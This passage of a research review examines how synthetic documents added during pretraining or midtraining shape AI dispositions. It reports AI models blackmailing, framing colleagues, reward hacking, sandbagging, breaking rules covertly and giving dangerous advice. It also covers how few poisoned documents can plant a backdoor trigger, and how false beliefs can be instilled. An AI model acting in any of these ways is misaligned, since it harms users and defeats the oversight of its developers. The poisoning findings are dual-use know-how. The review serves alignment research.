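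Fewer documents can also be enough if they are better. Slocum and colleagues started with documents that were vague, contradicted the description of the imagined world, and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Revising them to agree with the description, or to support its claims more directly, made the model considerably more likely to believe those claims. Making them more realistic mattered much less. Since variety also helps a model reason from a claim, 10,000 varied, consistent documents may be more effective than 40,000 that repeat a few forms or contradict each other.

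The format mattered less. Conversations between a user and an assistant worked as well as documents if the model trained on both sides of the conversation. They worked less well with the usual method, which trains only on the assistant's replies.

Research on poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in a training corpus, gives a reason to measure added text by the number of documents instead of their share of the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The planted documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The number of documents needed to do this stayed nearly the same, although the largest corpus was more than forty times the size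 of the smallest.

The same may not hold for counterexamples. If a trigger appears almost nowhere else in the corpus, adding ordinary text does not add examples of the trigger followed by normal behaviour. But a larger web corpus contains more stories about AIs, which compete with the counterexamples. Souly and colleagues' finding is therefore stronger evidence about a disposition tied to a new name or an unusual situation than about one that covers AIs in general.

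### What would a commercial corpus need?

The table lists the main results in order of the amount of added text. The percentages for Baines and colleagues are how often models followed the charter after ambiguous examples. Those for Tice and colleagues are how often post-trained models chose the aligned answer with no description in the prompt.

| Tokens added | Experiment | With the documents | Without them |
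|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Baines and colleagues, 12B model | 18% | 21% |
| 1–5 million | Slocum and colleagues, 70B model | Belief in a false claim usually emerges | – |
| 5 million | Baines and colleagues, 12B model | 39% | 29% |
| 5 million | Baines and colleagues, 27B model | 48% | 40% |
| 19 million | Baines and colleagues, 12B model | 49% | 18% |
| 20 million | Baines and colleagues, 110B model | 84% | 53% |
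| 50 million | Baines and colleagues, 4B model | 12% | 9% |
| 50 million | Baines and colleagues, 12B model | 65% | 22% |
| 50 million | Baines and colleagues, 27B model | 62% | 26% |
| 190 million | Baines and colleagues, 27B model | 75% | 43% |
| 190 million | Baines and colleagues, 110B model | 90% | 37% |
| 500 million, in midtraining | Tice and colleagues, 6.9B model | 76% | 65% |
| 500 million, in a final stage | Tice and colleagues, 6.9B model | 85% | 65% |
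| 1 billion | Baines and colleagues, 110B model | 89% | No control |
| 5.5 billion, throughout | Tice and colleagues, 6.9B model | 87% | 65% |

Suppose a developer has a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about as much as Meta used for Llama 3.3. If the effect depends on the share of counterexamples in the corpus, keeping them at 1% takes 150 billion tokens. Writing them would cost $75,000 at the $500 per billion tokens that Tice and colleagues paid. The developer would also need about 200 million documents of the same average length as theirs, and keeping that many documents varied could be harder than paying for them.

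If the number of added tokens matters, rather than their share of the corpus, the original 5.5 billion would be enough. They would cost less than $3,000 and make up about one token in 2,700 of the corpus. The half-billion tokens from the final-stage experiment would cost about $250 and make up one token in 30,000.

A developer could also keep the 1% share only in midtraining. If midtraining took up about 9% of training, as it did for Tice and colleagues, this would require nearly 14 billion tokens and cost about $7,000.

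The evidence suggests that documents added late in training are needed in a roughly fixed number, whatever the size of the pretraining corpus. The 10,000 documents that changed Llama 3.3's beliefs amount to about one token for every 3 million in its pretraining. They worked because they made up half of a short final stage, where the size of the earlier corpus seems to matter little. It is not yet known whether a fixed number is also enough when the documents are scattered through pretraining. Tice and colleagues tested only one size of corpus, and they leave the question of larger models to future work.

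These costs range from hundreds of dollars to tens of thousands, which is little next to the cost of training a model on 15 trillion tokens. It still makes sense to start with a small, concentrated batch of added text near the end of training, because the developer can change it without repeating pretraining. The developer can then put the model through its real post-training, measure how much of the change remains, and add more text if the effect is too weak.

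## What must the added documents say?

Two sets of documents with the same number of tokens can have very different effects, depending on their content. Suppose a developer wants a model that does not deceive people. The simplest counterexample is a page stating that AIs do not deceive people. A language model could easily write millions of such pages, but they may do little good and could do harm.

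### Denials and excuses

Mayne and colleagues found in *Negation Neglect* (2026) that documents denying a claim can teach a model that the claim is true. If the same is true of dispositions, a million pages saying that AIs never deceive their developers could strengthen the model's association between AIs and deception.

Language models have long had trouble with negation. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary pretraining does not fully teach it, including a finding that BERT mostly ignores negation. A denial such as "AIs do not deceive" also puts "AIs" and "deceive" in the same sentence. GPT-J gave Tokyo as the place where Yutaka Abe died because his name and the city often appeared together, and a model might similarly connect AIs with deception.

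Denials do not always backfire. One document set by Hu and colleagues described a Claude that never reward hacks. It used words related to reward hacking about as often as the set in which Claude hacks frequently, yet it lowered the rate of reward hacking in their largest model from 4.7% to 3.5%. It may have worked because the documents also described what Claude does instead, which is carry out what the user intended.

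As a side effect, though, the same model reasoned about how to get a high reward in 2.2% of its responses, up from 0.5%. Hu and colleagues believe this happened because some documents argued that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. Those documents showed the right behaviour but gave a reason for it that developers would not want the model to have.

Another approach is to describe the unwanted behaviour as acceptable, in the hope that a model that learns it will not see itself as bad. *Shallow Beliefs* tested this with documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws in their tests, such as a magazine-style article titled "When We Learned to Love the Hack". After training on them, Llama 3.3 70B spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on coding problems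 that the model could pass only by cheating. After this training, the models with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of behaviour such as blackmail and framing a colleague, and those without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

The documents made things worse, and they also taught the model how the cheats work, so it learned to cheat sooner. A similar message in the prompt during reinforcement learning, however, prevented the wider misbehaviour. Documents that connected reward hacking with particular ethical views, a link the model had no existing tendency to accept or reject, shaped its later behaviour as intended. The researchers conclude that documents can create a new association more reliably than they can override an old one. This gives developers a reason to write documents that show an AI doing something else instead of ones that try to change what the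 bad behaviour means.

### How much misbehaviour can a counterexample show?

A document about resisting temptation has to describe the temptation. Tice and colleagues deliberately included it, and the AIs in their documents often consider a misaligned action before rejecting it. Kutasov and colleagues, however, told the model that wrote their documents never to quote Claude or another real AI behaving badly, because a model trained on such quotes could learn to see that behavior as its own.

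The two policies are compatible, since an AI can consider a bad option without taking it. But an experiment in *Story Imprinting* (2026) suggests that even a few documents in which the AI takes the bad option could do a lot of damage. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking suddenly becomes insulting, and the helper responds with advice that sounds friendly but is subtly harmful. In the other 5,900, everyone stays polite and the advice is good.

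When users insulted it, the trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations, on subjects the stories had not covered. With only harmless stories, the figure was 0.9%. The model never gave harmful advice to users who stayed polite, so a test without insults would have missed the problem. If under 2% of the stories can cause this, a developer needs to check a collection of counterexamples for rare lapses as well as average quality.

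### Actions and reasons

The clearest evidence that reasons matter comes from example conversations, which are easier to vary in a controlled way than documents. Kutasov and colleagues tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime in three simulated tasks. They generated thousands of similar scenarios, kept the responses in which the model behaved well, and trained it on those. This helped surprisingly little, although every example showed the model passing up nearly the same opportunity to misbehave as in the test.

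They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, which they removed before training. The best version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, argue openly against rules it considers unjust, and leave the final decision to humans. In the new responses, the AI made the same choices but explained them differently. In one response written without the instruction, an AI that assesses damaged boats declines to sabotage a rival system, but spends most of its reasoning on how the rival affects its own goals. In a response written with the instruction, an AI declines to alter performance data because that would falsify records, and plans to tell people openly that their measure is flawed.

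| Training examples | Tokens | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Model resists the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Model resists and gives ethical reasons | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The last row is the most surprising. In these examples the user has the dilemma, and Claude only gives advice. In one, a security engineer at a power company asks whether automated defences should be allowed to shut off more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, because that decision belongs to people who know the grid and are accountable for it. It asks why an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up the approvals. The exchange involves no tools and nothing resembling blackmail. Yet 3 million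 tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples close to the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour.

After each answer was drafted, a fresh copy of Claude read the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training, so the format alone was not responsible for the improvement. Skipping a similar revision of the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%.

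Kutasov and colleagues infer that the advice teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. That is plausible, but rewriting an answer can also change its tone, how careful it is and how well it fits the situation, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the reasoning. It does show that examples containing the right choice can still be poor training data.

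Some evidence from documents also supports this. *Model Spec Midtraining* found that a model can generalise better when its training gives the reasons behind a behaviour and not just the behaviour, and Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* builds on that finding. But documents that give reasons still need specific cases. When Baines and colleagues replaced worked decisions with general description, their documents became less effective. The safest design is probably a document in which an AI makes a specific choice and explains it with reasons the developer endorses.

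### Documents about a constitution

Anthropic's constitution covers many situations, so a model that learned it would have principles to apply where its training included no examples. Cho and colleagues pursue the same idea in *Constitutional Midtraining* (2026).

Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of writing about the constitution. Some documents described Claude following it, and others described AIs in general doing so. A third kind claimed that AIs that follow one part of the constitution also follow the rest, so that training on one behaviour might also produce the others. The most effective documents either imitated ordinary web text, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, as a student might write about their country's constitution. The researchers think that open-ended discussion lets the model explore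 the details in a way that a list of instructions would not, and that the variety of formats also helped.

The instructions to the writing model asked for a range of tones, including critical and neutral ones, so that the documents would not all praise the constitution. They also allowed documents that were partly off topic. A corpus of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A large corpus that strongly emphasized stories about well-behaved AIs lowered it from 65% to 19%. The constitution does not mention the blackmail scenario, so the model had to apply what it had learned to a new situation.

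These figures are not comparable with the 1% from the advice conversations, although they look worse. The document experiments started from a base model and added only a little general chat training, and the 22% starting point for the conversations was an average over three tests.

### Documents or conversations?

To compare the formats more directly, Kutasov and colleagues turned each document into a conversation in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude answers with a lightly rephrased version of the document. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the conversations. On open-ended questions about values, the documents had only a slight advantage.

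Their explanation is that a model usually learns facts from documents, while conversations mostly teach it how to use what it has learned. Training it to answer with facts it has not learned may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh report a much larger gap in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to show more concern for animals, one on about 3,000 documents and the other on questions and answers with similar content. On a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, the copy trained on documents scored 77% and the other scored 40%. However, the first copy trained on 5.1 million tokens of relevant text and the second on only 0.2 million, because it learned only from the assistant's short replies. This difference in the amount of text could explain much of the result.

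Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents are mostly institutional reports in which competent organisations routinely consider animal welfare and get better results. None of them tells the reader to care about animals. The researchers hoped that the model would treat compassion as part of doing a job well instead of repeating moral phrases. They did not train a model on openly moralising documents for comparison, so it is unclear how much avoiding moralising mattered. The model also showed more compassion towards people, whom the documents did not cover.

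For behaviour, Google DeepMind had more success with conversations than with documents. Its researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash a set of desirable traits through documents, conversations or both. They tested the models on tasks far from the training examples, such as playing a therapist whose client has delusions, or working as an agent under pressure to break rules. Conversations improved the results on every safety test, and documents improved most of them. Using both often worked better than using conversations alone.

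The documents were much better at teaching the model to name the traits when someone asked about important values. The early versions taught little else, and the model could list traits that it did not reliably show in conversation. But in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, models that knew the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. Those models all had some general chat training after the documents and differed mainly in the documents. Knowledge may therefore be a useful guide when comparing similar collections, but it is not enough to show that any one collection has worked.

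### Why did stories work in one study and not in another?

The prior that developers worry about comes partly from science fiction, so an obvious remedy is to add better science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues gave a pretrained model the constitution and asked it to write stories about a superintelligent AI that embodies the document. The stories were clearly fictional and did not target the test scenarios. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by general chat training, significantly reduced misbehaviour compared with chat training alone.

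A second collection had about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) about an AI with what the researchers call good mental health. The AI sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, while the narration describes its thoughts and feelings. Many of the stories are about ordinary awkward exchanges with users. Adding them to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the psychological theme mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have had the same effect.

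Tice and colleagues had far less success with either of two collections of fiction than with documents based on test questions, which brought a filtered model's misalignment rate down to 2% on the article questions. They added each collection to the midtraining text of the same kind of model. One consisted of 5,219 public-domain works of fiction rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The other had 28,872 stories, set in many places and periods, about a virtuous character who acts on a list of principles and is identified by a special token instead of a name.

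The token stories had some effect when the prompt told the model that it was that character, since the model then did better than the unedited one. But filtering alone had already improved the model, so it may account for part of the gain.

Tice and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The first is that their other documents resembled the test. This must account for a good part of the gap, because language models wrote those documents from the test questions. It cannot explain all of it, since Kutasov and colleagues' stories also differed from their tests in subject. Those stories may have resembled the tests in form, however. If a model treats the blackmail scenario as the opening of a drama, training on dramas in which the AI behaves well is closer to the test than it looks. Tice and colleagues' test questions, which offer a bare choice between A and B, have little in common with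 a story.

Density is another possible explanation, because most of the words in long fiction go to plot, scenery and other characters. The rewritten books average nearly 170,000 tokens each, the token stories about 12,000, and the documents based on test questions about 740. Kutasov and colleagues' second set of stories averages about 2,500. Tice and colleagues' model could process only about 16,000 tokens at a time in midtraining, so it would have had to process a typical book in ten or more pieces, many of which probably showed no important decision by the AI. In total, the books contained more than sixty times as many tokens as the 14 million that helped Claude, but the extra text did not make up for the lack of focus.

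The remaining explanation is model size. A model with 6.9 billion weights may be too small to generalize from a story about an AI's loyalty on a river raft to high-stakes decisions. This is also credible, because larger models responded better to documents in Baines and colleagues' experiments. The Claude models also received their stories in a concentrated stage, while Tice and colleagues scattered theirs through 50 billion tokens.

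Density and similarity seem the stronger explanations, since both distinguish the failed fiction from documents that worked in a model of the same size. Model size may determine how much the documents can differ from the test before the effect disappears. Training the small model on short stories about unrelated good deeds would help settle the question. Until then, a developer with a small model should write about the situations of concern, and one with a large model can also include stories about other things.

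### Which characters does a model learn from?

Stories can also influence a model through details that a developer might not think of as content. In another experiment from *Story Imprinting*, a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets and never mentions disliking the work, but shows signs of it, such as fingers that stop over the keyboard. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6, an open Chinese model, chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 16% of the time, compared with 43% after stories with neutral narration and 66% after stories in which the helper seemed to enjoy spreadsheets. This supports Kutasov and colleagues' decision to describe the AI's inner life. It also means that a counterexample about an AI that grudgingly does the right thing may teach the model to be grudging too.

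A model also learns more from some characters than from others. The researchers mixed 4,000 stories about a polite, helpful character with 4,000 about a dismissive one, and gave each character a pointless habit. When someone told them not to do something, one began talking about bees and the other about crows. In ordinary conversations, the trained model showed the helpful character's habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10%. The researchers also swapped the habits between the characters to rule out the possibility that one habit was easier to learn.

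A prompt that made the model dismissive brought out the dismissive character's habit instead, which shows that the model had learned both habits. A character's influence depended on how closely it resembled the one the model was playing. Even a polite character who asked for help had less influence than the helper, about 20% compared with 30%.

Some of these resemblances are hard to predict. In otherwise identical stories, GPT-4.1 took up a character's habits about 50% of the time when the character had a cup or sweatshirt from a university such as Yale, and 22% of the time when the item was from a less prestigious university. The researchers suggest that the model represents the assistant as similar to people from elite universities.

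The honest AI in a counterexample should therefore resemble the assistant whose behaviour the developer wants to change: helpful, polite and someone people come to for help. A faithful AI companion at the edge of someone else's adventure fits this description less well, which might be another reason the rewritten novels failed. The characters in *Story Imprinting* were all human, so stories about conscientious doctors or engineers might also be useful, and they are far more common than stories about conscientious machines. These results may not carry over to large document collections. *Story Imprinting* mostly trained its models to write the stories in reply to a user's request, and a harmless habit is easier to pass on than resistance to temptation. However, the preference for similar characters largely reappeared when it trained a base model on the stories alone.

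### Patterns across a whole collection

A collection of documents can teach a model something absurd even when each document is sensible. Google DeepMind researchers wrote conversations in which the model asks for clarification when a request is vague. Each conversation was reasonable, but the trained model began asking for clarification all the time, even about "What is 1+1?". The examples were meant to teach the model to ask when a request is vague, but nearly all of them ended with a question, so the rule "always ask" fit them just as well.

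Counterexamples carry the same risk. If every document about an AI shows it nobly refusing a chance to deceive someone, the model may come to see temptations everywhere, or to lecture users who have asked for nothing wrong. The remedy is to include cases where the trait does not apply or has to give way to something else. Google DeepMind got the best results from a description of traits that explained how to weigh them against each other and when not to follow them, whereas a short list led to documents that forced a trait into situations where it did not fit. Its researchers also found it helpful to plan, before writing each document, which trait it should show, what action would show it, and how the reader would learn why the AI acted that way.

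They found similar problems in the plots. In many early documents, a character criticises Gemini and then suddenly realises that Gemini was right. The researchers suspected that this was confusing because the complaint comes first, so they told the writing model to avoid it. They also ruled out text that reads like corporate praise. To find such patterns, they had a language model read batches of documents together and list what recurred, then counted how often each pattern appeared in a larger sample.

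Their evidence for most of this advice is informal. They spent weeks on midtraining that did not work, and the recommendations describe how the later, successful documents differed from the earlier ones. They did not test each change separately. In the one pattern experiment they report, removing conversations that opened by validating the user's feelings reduced such openings from 26% of the model's responses to 20%, but did not affect how often the model confirmed a client's delusions.

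Some of the advice also conflicts with what worked elsewhere. Brazilek and Tidmarsh deliberately repeated phrases such as "welfare considerations" to strengthen the association between compassion and good outcomes. They also found appeals to trusted institutions especially effective, but Slocum and colleagues found that a source's credibility made little difference.

The most practical point of agreement is that revising draft answers improves the data. Kutasov and colleagues got most of the benefit of their advice data from rewriting the answers, and Google DeepMind's researchers recommend that developers with a limited budget save their best model for criticising and rewriting drafts. In their experience, when a model criticises and rewrites even a bad draft, the result can be better than the same model's first attempt.

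## Does the effect reach realistic tasks and survive later training?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested this on models close to their commercial ones. OpenAI trained a model on documents about well-behaved AIs and found no overall benefit in agent tasks after reasoning training. Anthropic trained one on documents about its constitution and found that the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning.

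Added documents can fail because the model never applies their lesson to situations unlike the documents, or because it applies the lesson at first and loses it during later training. Testing only the finished model often doesn't show which of these happened.

### OpenAI: reasoning training without safety training

OpenAI used Tice and colleagues' documents in a near-replication of their experiment on a more capable model. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. They trained one on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs take the aligned action and another on the same number in which AIs take the misaligned action. The third version skipped this stage.

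All three versions then went through the same reasoning training, which consisted of example solutions followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other problems with checkable answers. OpenAI left out safety training because it might have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect. After the reasoning training, the versions were about equally good at science questions and programming.

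On the two-answer questions, the version with aligned documents did best and the one with misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found, and all three versions chose the aligned answer much more often than the earlier models. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions, which are slightly less like the documents.

The order mostly disappeared in seven chat tests. One used real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to draw out deception, and another gave the model a chance to remove safety checks to make a system more efficient. On five tests, the versions with aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same. The version with aligned documents did better in a blackmail scenario, and the one with misaligned documents did better on a benchmark about concern for people's long-term well-being. On every chat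 test, both did at least as well as the version with no documents.

The three versions did not differ significantly on average in the agent tasks. Some of these tasks measure covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. Others are coding problems that can't be solved honestly, so a model that passes must have cheated. The version with aligned documents did best on tests of colluding with another agent and falsifying logs, but worst on a test of checking long documents. Some of the aligned documents cover situations close to collusion, including one in which an AI that monitors another AI's code has to choose between deception and telling the truth. With so few tests, though, the pattern could be chance.

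OpenAI has no good explanation for why misaligned documents sometimes helped more than aligned ones. It hypothesizes that both kinds make alignment failures more salient to the model, which then learns good behaviour more efficiently from reinforcement learning. Consistent with this, scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning, even though it included no safety training. Similarly, Tice and colleagues' model with misaligned documents ended up better behaved than the unedited one.

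The experiment cannot confirm the hypothesis because it did not include a model trained on 340 million tokens about an unrelated subject. Extra text of any kind might have produced some of the gain. OpenAI also notes that documents about AI safety could make a model better at recognising tests, which would raise its scores without improving its behaviour outside tests.

### Anthropic: reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness

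Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a Claude Haiku-class model. They trained the baseline only on general chat and agent examples, mostly harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding. They trained the second version on the constitution documents first and then on the same examples. For the third and fourth versions, they followed the documents with better conversations, about harmlessness for the third and about the model's own values for the fourth.

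All four models then went through reinforcement learning in environments that target harmless behaviour. During this training, the researchers tracked them on blackmail and similar agent tasks, on questions about the constitution, and on a broad automated assessment. The models that started out better aligned stayed ahead throughout, misbehaving less and showing more behaviour that the researchers considered admirable.

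Harmlessness training could have brought all four versions to the same level, making the documents redundant, but it did not. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its usual post-training on a model of this class, the misalignment rate fell only slightly and levelled off early. The documents seem to have supplied something that this training did not. This may be because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses the model already produces, so it has more good responses to strengthen when the model starts with better ones.

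Only the comparison between the baseline and the second version isolates the effect of the documents, because the other two versions also had different conversations. No version was trained on documents about misbehaving AIs or on unrelated text, so Anthropic's result doesn't rule out OpenAI's hypothesis that any documents on the subject would help.

The later training also pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating. Anthropic reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 never blackmail in its test, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. But the company changed its conversations, environments and rewards over the same period, so we can't tell from these results how much the documents contributed.

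### What could explain the difference?

The amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens, and Anthropic's main collection of constitution documents had just over 300 million. Model size is harder to assess because neither company says how large its model was, but each model was small compared with the company's commercial models.

The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. Both companies used versions of the same blackmail scenario, and the documents about good behaviour helped in both. OpenAI's negative results come from other tests, including the impossible coding problems, and Anthropic does not claim that its documents prevent cheating. But Anthropic also saw improvement on its broad automated assessment, so its result isn't limited to the blackmail scenario.

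The content of the documents may matter more. Anthropic's documents describe the character the model will later play and discuss its principles in many settings. OpenAI's describe various AIs making choices based on test questions. Anthropic's documents also lowered the blackmail rate on an agent task before any reinforcement learning, when the model had received only general chat training after them.

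OpenAI's model, by contrast, still showed the documents' influence on the two-answer questions after reinforcement learning, but hardly anywhere else. If reasoning training had simply erased that influence, the difference on the questions should have disappeared too, so it seems more likely that the influence never extended far beyond them. It may also have weakened during training, since OpenAI says the effects of the misaligned documents tend to disappear with reasoning training.

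The other plausible explanation is that documents need matching training afterwards. Li and colleagues tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using an email agent that finds out it may be replaced and can leak company data or endanger an employee. They trained two open models on documents about a set of principles, on conversations that follow those principles, or on both. The combination lowered the misalignment rate from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone lowered it nearly as much. OpenAI's model had no such conversations, while Anthropic's had reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

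Li and colleagues' results also suggest that documents may help less as the amount of later training increases. They kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and increased the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. The documents always helped, but when the conversations included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B eventually reached nearly zero misalignment without them. A harder test might still have shown a difference. They conclude that the advantage might not last under heavy reasoning training, the kind OpenAI used.

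Later training that favours no particular motive can also weaken the effect. The charter documents used by Baines and colleagues had little influence after reinforcement learning without written reasoning, or after a few contrary examples. Baines and colleagues also report that *Constitutional Midtraining* found weaker benefits when models had to resist active pressure.

Of these explanations, content best accounts for why OpenAI found no overall effect in its agent tasks. But Anthropic changed the content and the later training together, so nobody has yet separated their effects.

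An experiment could test whether the documents' content or the later training explains the difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's results. It would train copies of the same pretrained model on either Anthropic's constitution documents or the documents OpenAI used, then give each copy reasoning training, with or without reinforcement learning for harmlessness. If only Anthropic's documents improved agent behaviour after reasoning training alone, their content would explain the difference. If both collections helped, but only when harmlessness training followed, the later training would explain it.

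The experiment would also need control models, some trained on the same amount of unrelated text and others on the same amount of text about AIs that reject the constitution. Without these, researchers could not tell whether the training had taught good behaviour or only made the subject more salient. Running every test before, during and after reinforcement learning would show whether the training never affected a task or its effect faded later.

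### A trained value that faded

Ordinary chat training can weaken a value even when it has nothing to do with that value. Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave both of their animal-welfare models further training on general instruction-following examples unrelated to animals, then repeated their test of reasoning about animal welfare:

| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
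|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 40% |
| 2,500 | 48% | 42% |
| 5,000 | 52% | 52% |

The documents' advantage shrank to 6 points after 2,500 examples and disappeared after 5,000. This loss is more worrying because the model trained on documents had also learned from about 27 times as much relevant text.

The last row does not mean that both models had lost everything they had learned. The model trained on questions and answers improved with the unrelated examples, probably in part because it got better at answering questions of any kind. In a separate experiment, general chat training raised a base model's score from 10% to between 17% and 20%. To find out how much concern for animals remained, the researchers would need a third model with the same general training but no text about animals.

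Some effects lasted longer. Models trained on documents about animals showed more compassion towards people than models trained on documents about urban density, and this difference remained significant after ordinary chat training. The test had only 15 questions, so the result is weak evidence that a broad value outlasts a specific one.

The method of later training also mattered. In another of their experiments, training on ordinary example conversations greatly reduced the model's compassion towards animals, but reinforcement learning that rewarded general helpfulness did not. This fits Anthropic's finding that the effect of documents can survive reinforcement learning. However, Baines and colleagues found that their documents had more influence after training on example answers, so reinforcement learning does not always preserve the effect better.

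Brazilek and Tidmarsh contrast their result with that of Tice and colleagues, whose counterexamples kept most of their benefit through post-training. They suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, because they added documents to a model that was already a chat assistant, while Tice and colleagues added theirs to base models. This explanation fits the comparison in the table but not the reinforcement learning experiment, in which the model started as a base model and still lost much of its compassion after ordinary chat training.

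The amount and content of the text are other possible reasons. Tice and colleagues added at least half a billion tokens, roughly a hundred times as much. Their post-training also included safety examples, which covered different risks but may still have supported the documents. The animal experiment adjusted a small set of extra weights instead of the whole model, which could make the change easier to undo. A developer who adds documents to a finished assistant should take particular care to retest it after any further training.

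### Using documents to limit what later training teaches

Documents can also influence what a model learns from flawed training data. Post-training examples often mix behavior a developer wants with behavior they don't, such as good programming with insecure code. However, Tice and colleagues found that their counterexamples did not stop examples of one narrow kind of bad behavior from making a model misbehave more widely.

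In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on documents describing how AIs may misbehave in a "quarantine" mode marked by that token, but behave normally everywhere else. In one document, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and an AI in this mode recommends rest and ibuprofen. In a note, a researcher explains that the AI would normally tell the person to get emergency help.

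The researchers trained Nemotron 3 Super, an open base model from NVIDIA with 120 billion weights, on 300 million tokens of these documents mixed with the same amount of ordinary text. After general chat training, they trained it on about 18,000 examples of dangerous advice about money, medicine and extreme sports. The prompts included the new token, which signalled that the model was in the special mode. In some runs the advice had a harmless feature, such as being in German or Shakespearean prose. They hoped the model would keep that feature but stop giving dangerous advice when the token was removed.

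This partly worked. With an ordinary prompt, the model gave dangerous advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompts but without the documents. On a wider set of misalignment tests, the rates were 17% and 41%. The writing styles mostly carried over, so the model still learned from the later examples, but the documents changed which features of those examples it went on to use.

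Some of the benefit came just from having a special mode. When the documents instead described an AI doing something harmless in that mode, such as relating every question to baking, misalignment still fell by about 9 points on dangerous advice and 13 on the wider tests.

The boundary was also easy to cross. Words that suggested a special setting brought much of the bad behaviour back, even without the token:

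| Prompt | Dangerous advice | Wider tests |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| "… in sandbox mode." | 38% | 27% |
| "… in simulation mode." | 43% | 33% |
| "… in quarantine mode." | 51% | 37% |

None of these prompts had caused a problem before the training on dangerous advice. The model had learned the bad behaviour and tied it to a loose group of cues instead of one exact token.

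O'Brien and colleagues then replaced the examples with reinforcement learning that rewarded dangerous advice. Without protection, misalignment rose almost to the maximum. In the model whose documents covered several kinds of misbehaviour, misalignment stayed near zero under an ordinary prompt in every run. Each model with narrower documents failed in at least one run. This is the clearest demonstration that the documents' effect can survive reinforcement learning that rewards the opposite behaviour, although the prompt in this experiment had told the model that the behaviour belonged to a special mode.

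In a second version, the reward depended both on dangerous advice and on following detailed formatting instructions. The models became better at following instructions in general, as intended. But adding similar formatting instructions to the test questions increased misalignment again, so the format had become a cue for bad behaviour.

The method's effect depends heavily on the amount of training text and on the model. With 10 million tokens of documents it had little effect, and with 300 million it worked best. With 1.8 billion, dangerous advice rose again, to 38%. Each document describes misbehaviour and restricts it to the special mode. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that too many documents make the misbehaviour more salient than the restriction. The same procedure did not work reliably in a model with 30 billion weights, and gave mixed results in one with 550 billion.

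Inoculation prompting, a simpler method that needs no midtraining, did at least as well as the documents in most comparisons. The developer tells the model during the flawed training that it is an assistant that gives dangerous advice, then removes that instruction. This led to less dangerous advice than the documents did and about the same rate on the wider tests. Documents were more consistent only when reinforcement learning rewarded dangerous advice alone. Both methods require the developer to know which part of the training data is flawed. The experiment shows that documents can affect what a model learns from later training, but none of the tests involved long agent tasks, so it doesn't show that this protection extends to realistic work.

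### Has anyone tested deletion in the same way?

No published study seems to have put a filtered model through reinforcement learning and then tested it on agent tasks. Tice and colleagues came closest. After they post-trained their filtered model, it chose the misaligned answer 4 to 10 points less often than the unfiltered model, so some of the benefit of deletion survived ordinary post-training. But that training did not include reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and the model was too small for agent tasks.

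The explanations for the results with added documents lead to different predictions about deletion. Kutasov and colleagues think a model falls back on its learned prior in situations that safety training doesn't cover. If so, deleting stories about treacherous AIs should help most in unfamiliar agent tasks, a benefit that two-answer questions would miss. OpenAI instead hypothesises that examples of alignment failures help a model learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. In that case, a filtered model would learn it more slowly and could end up worse than an unfiltered one.

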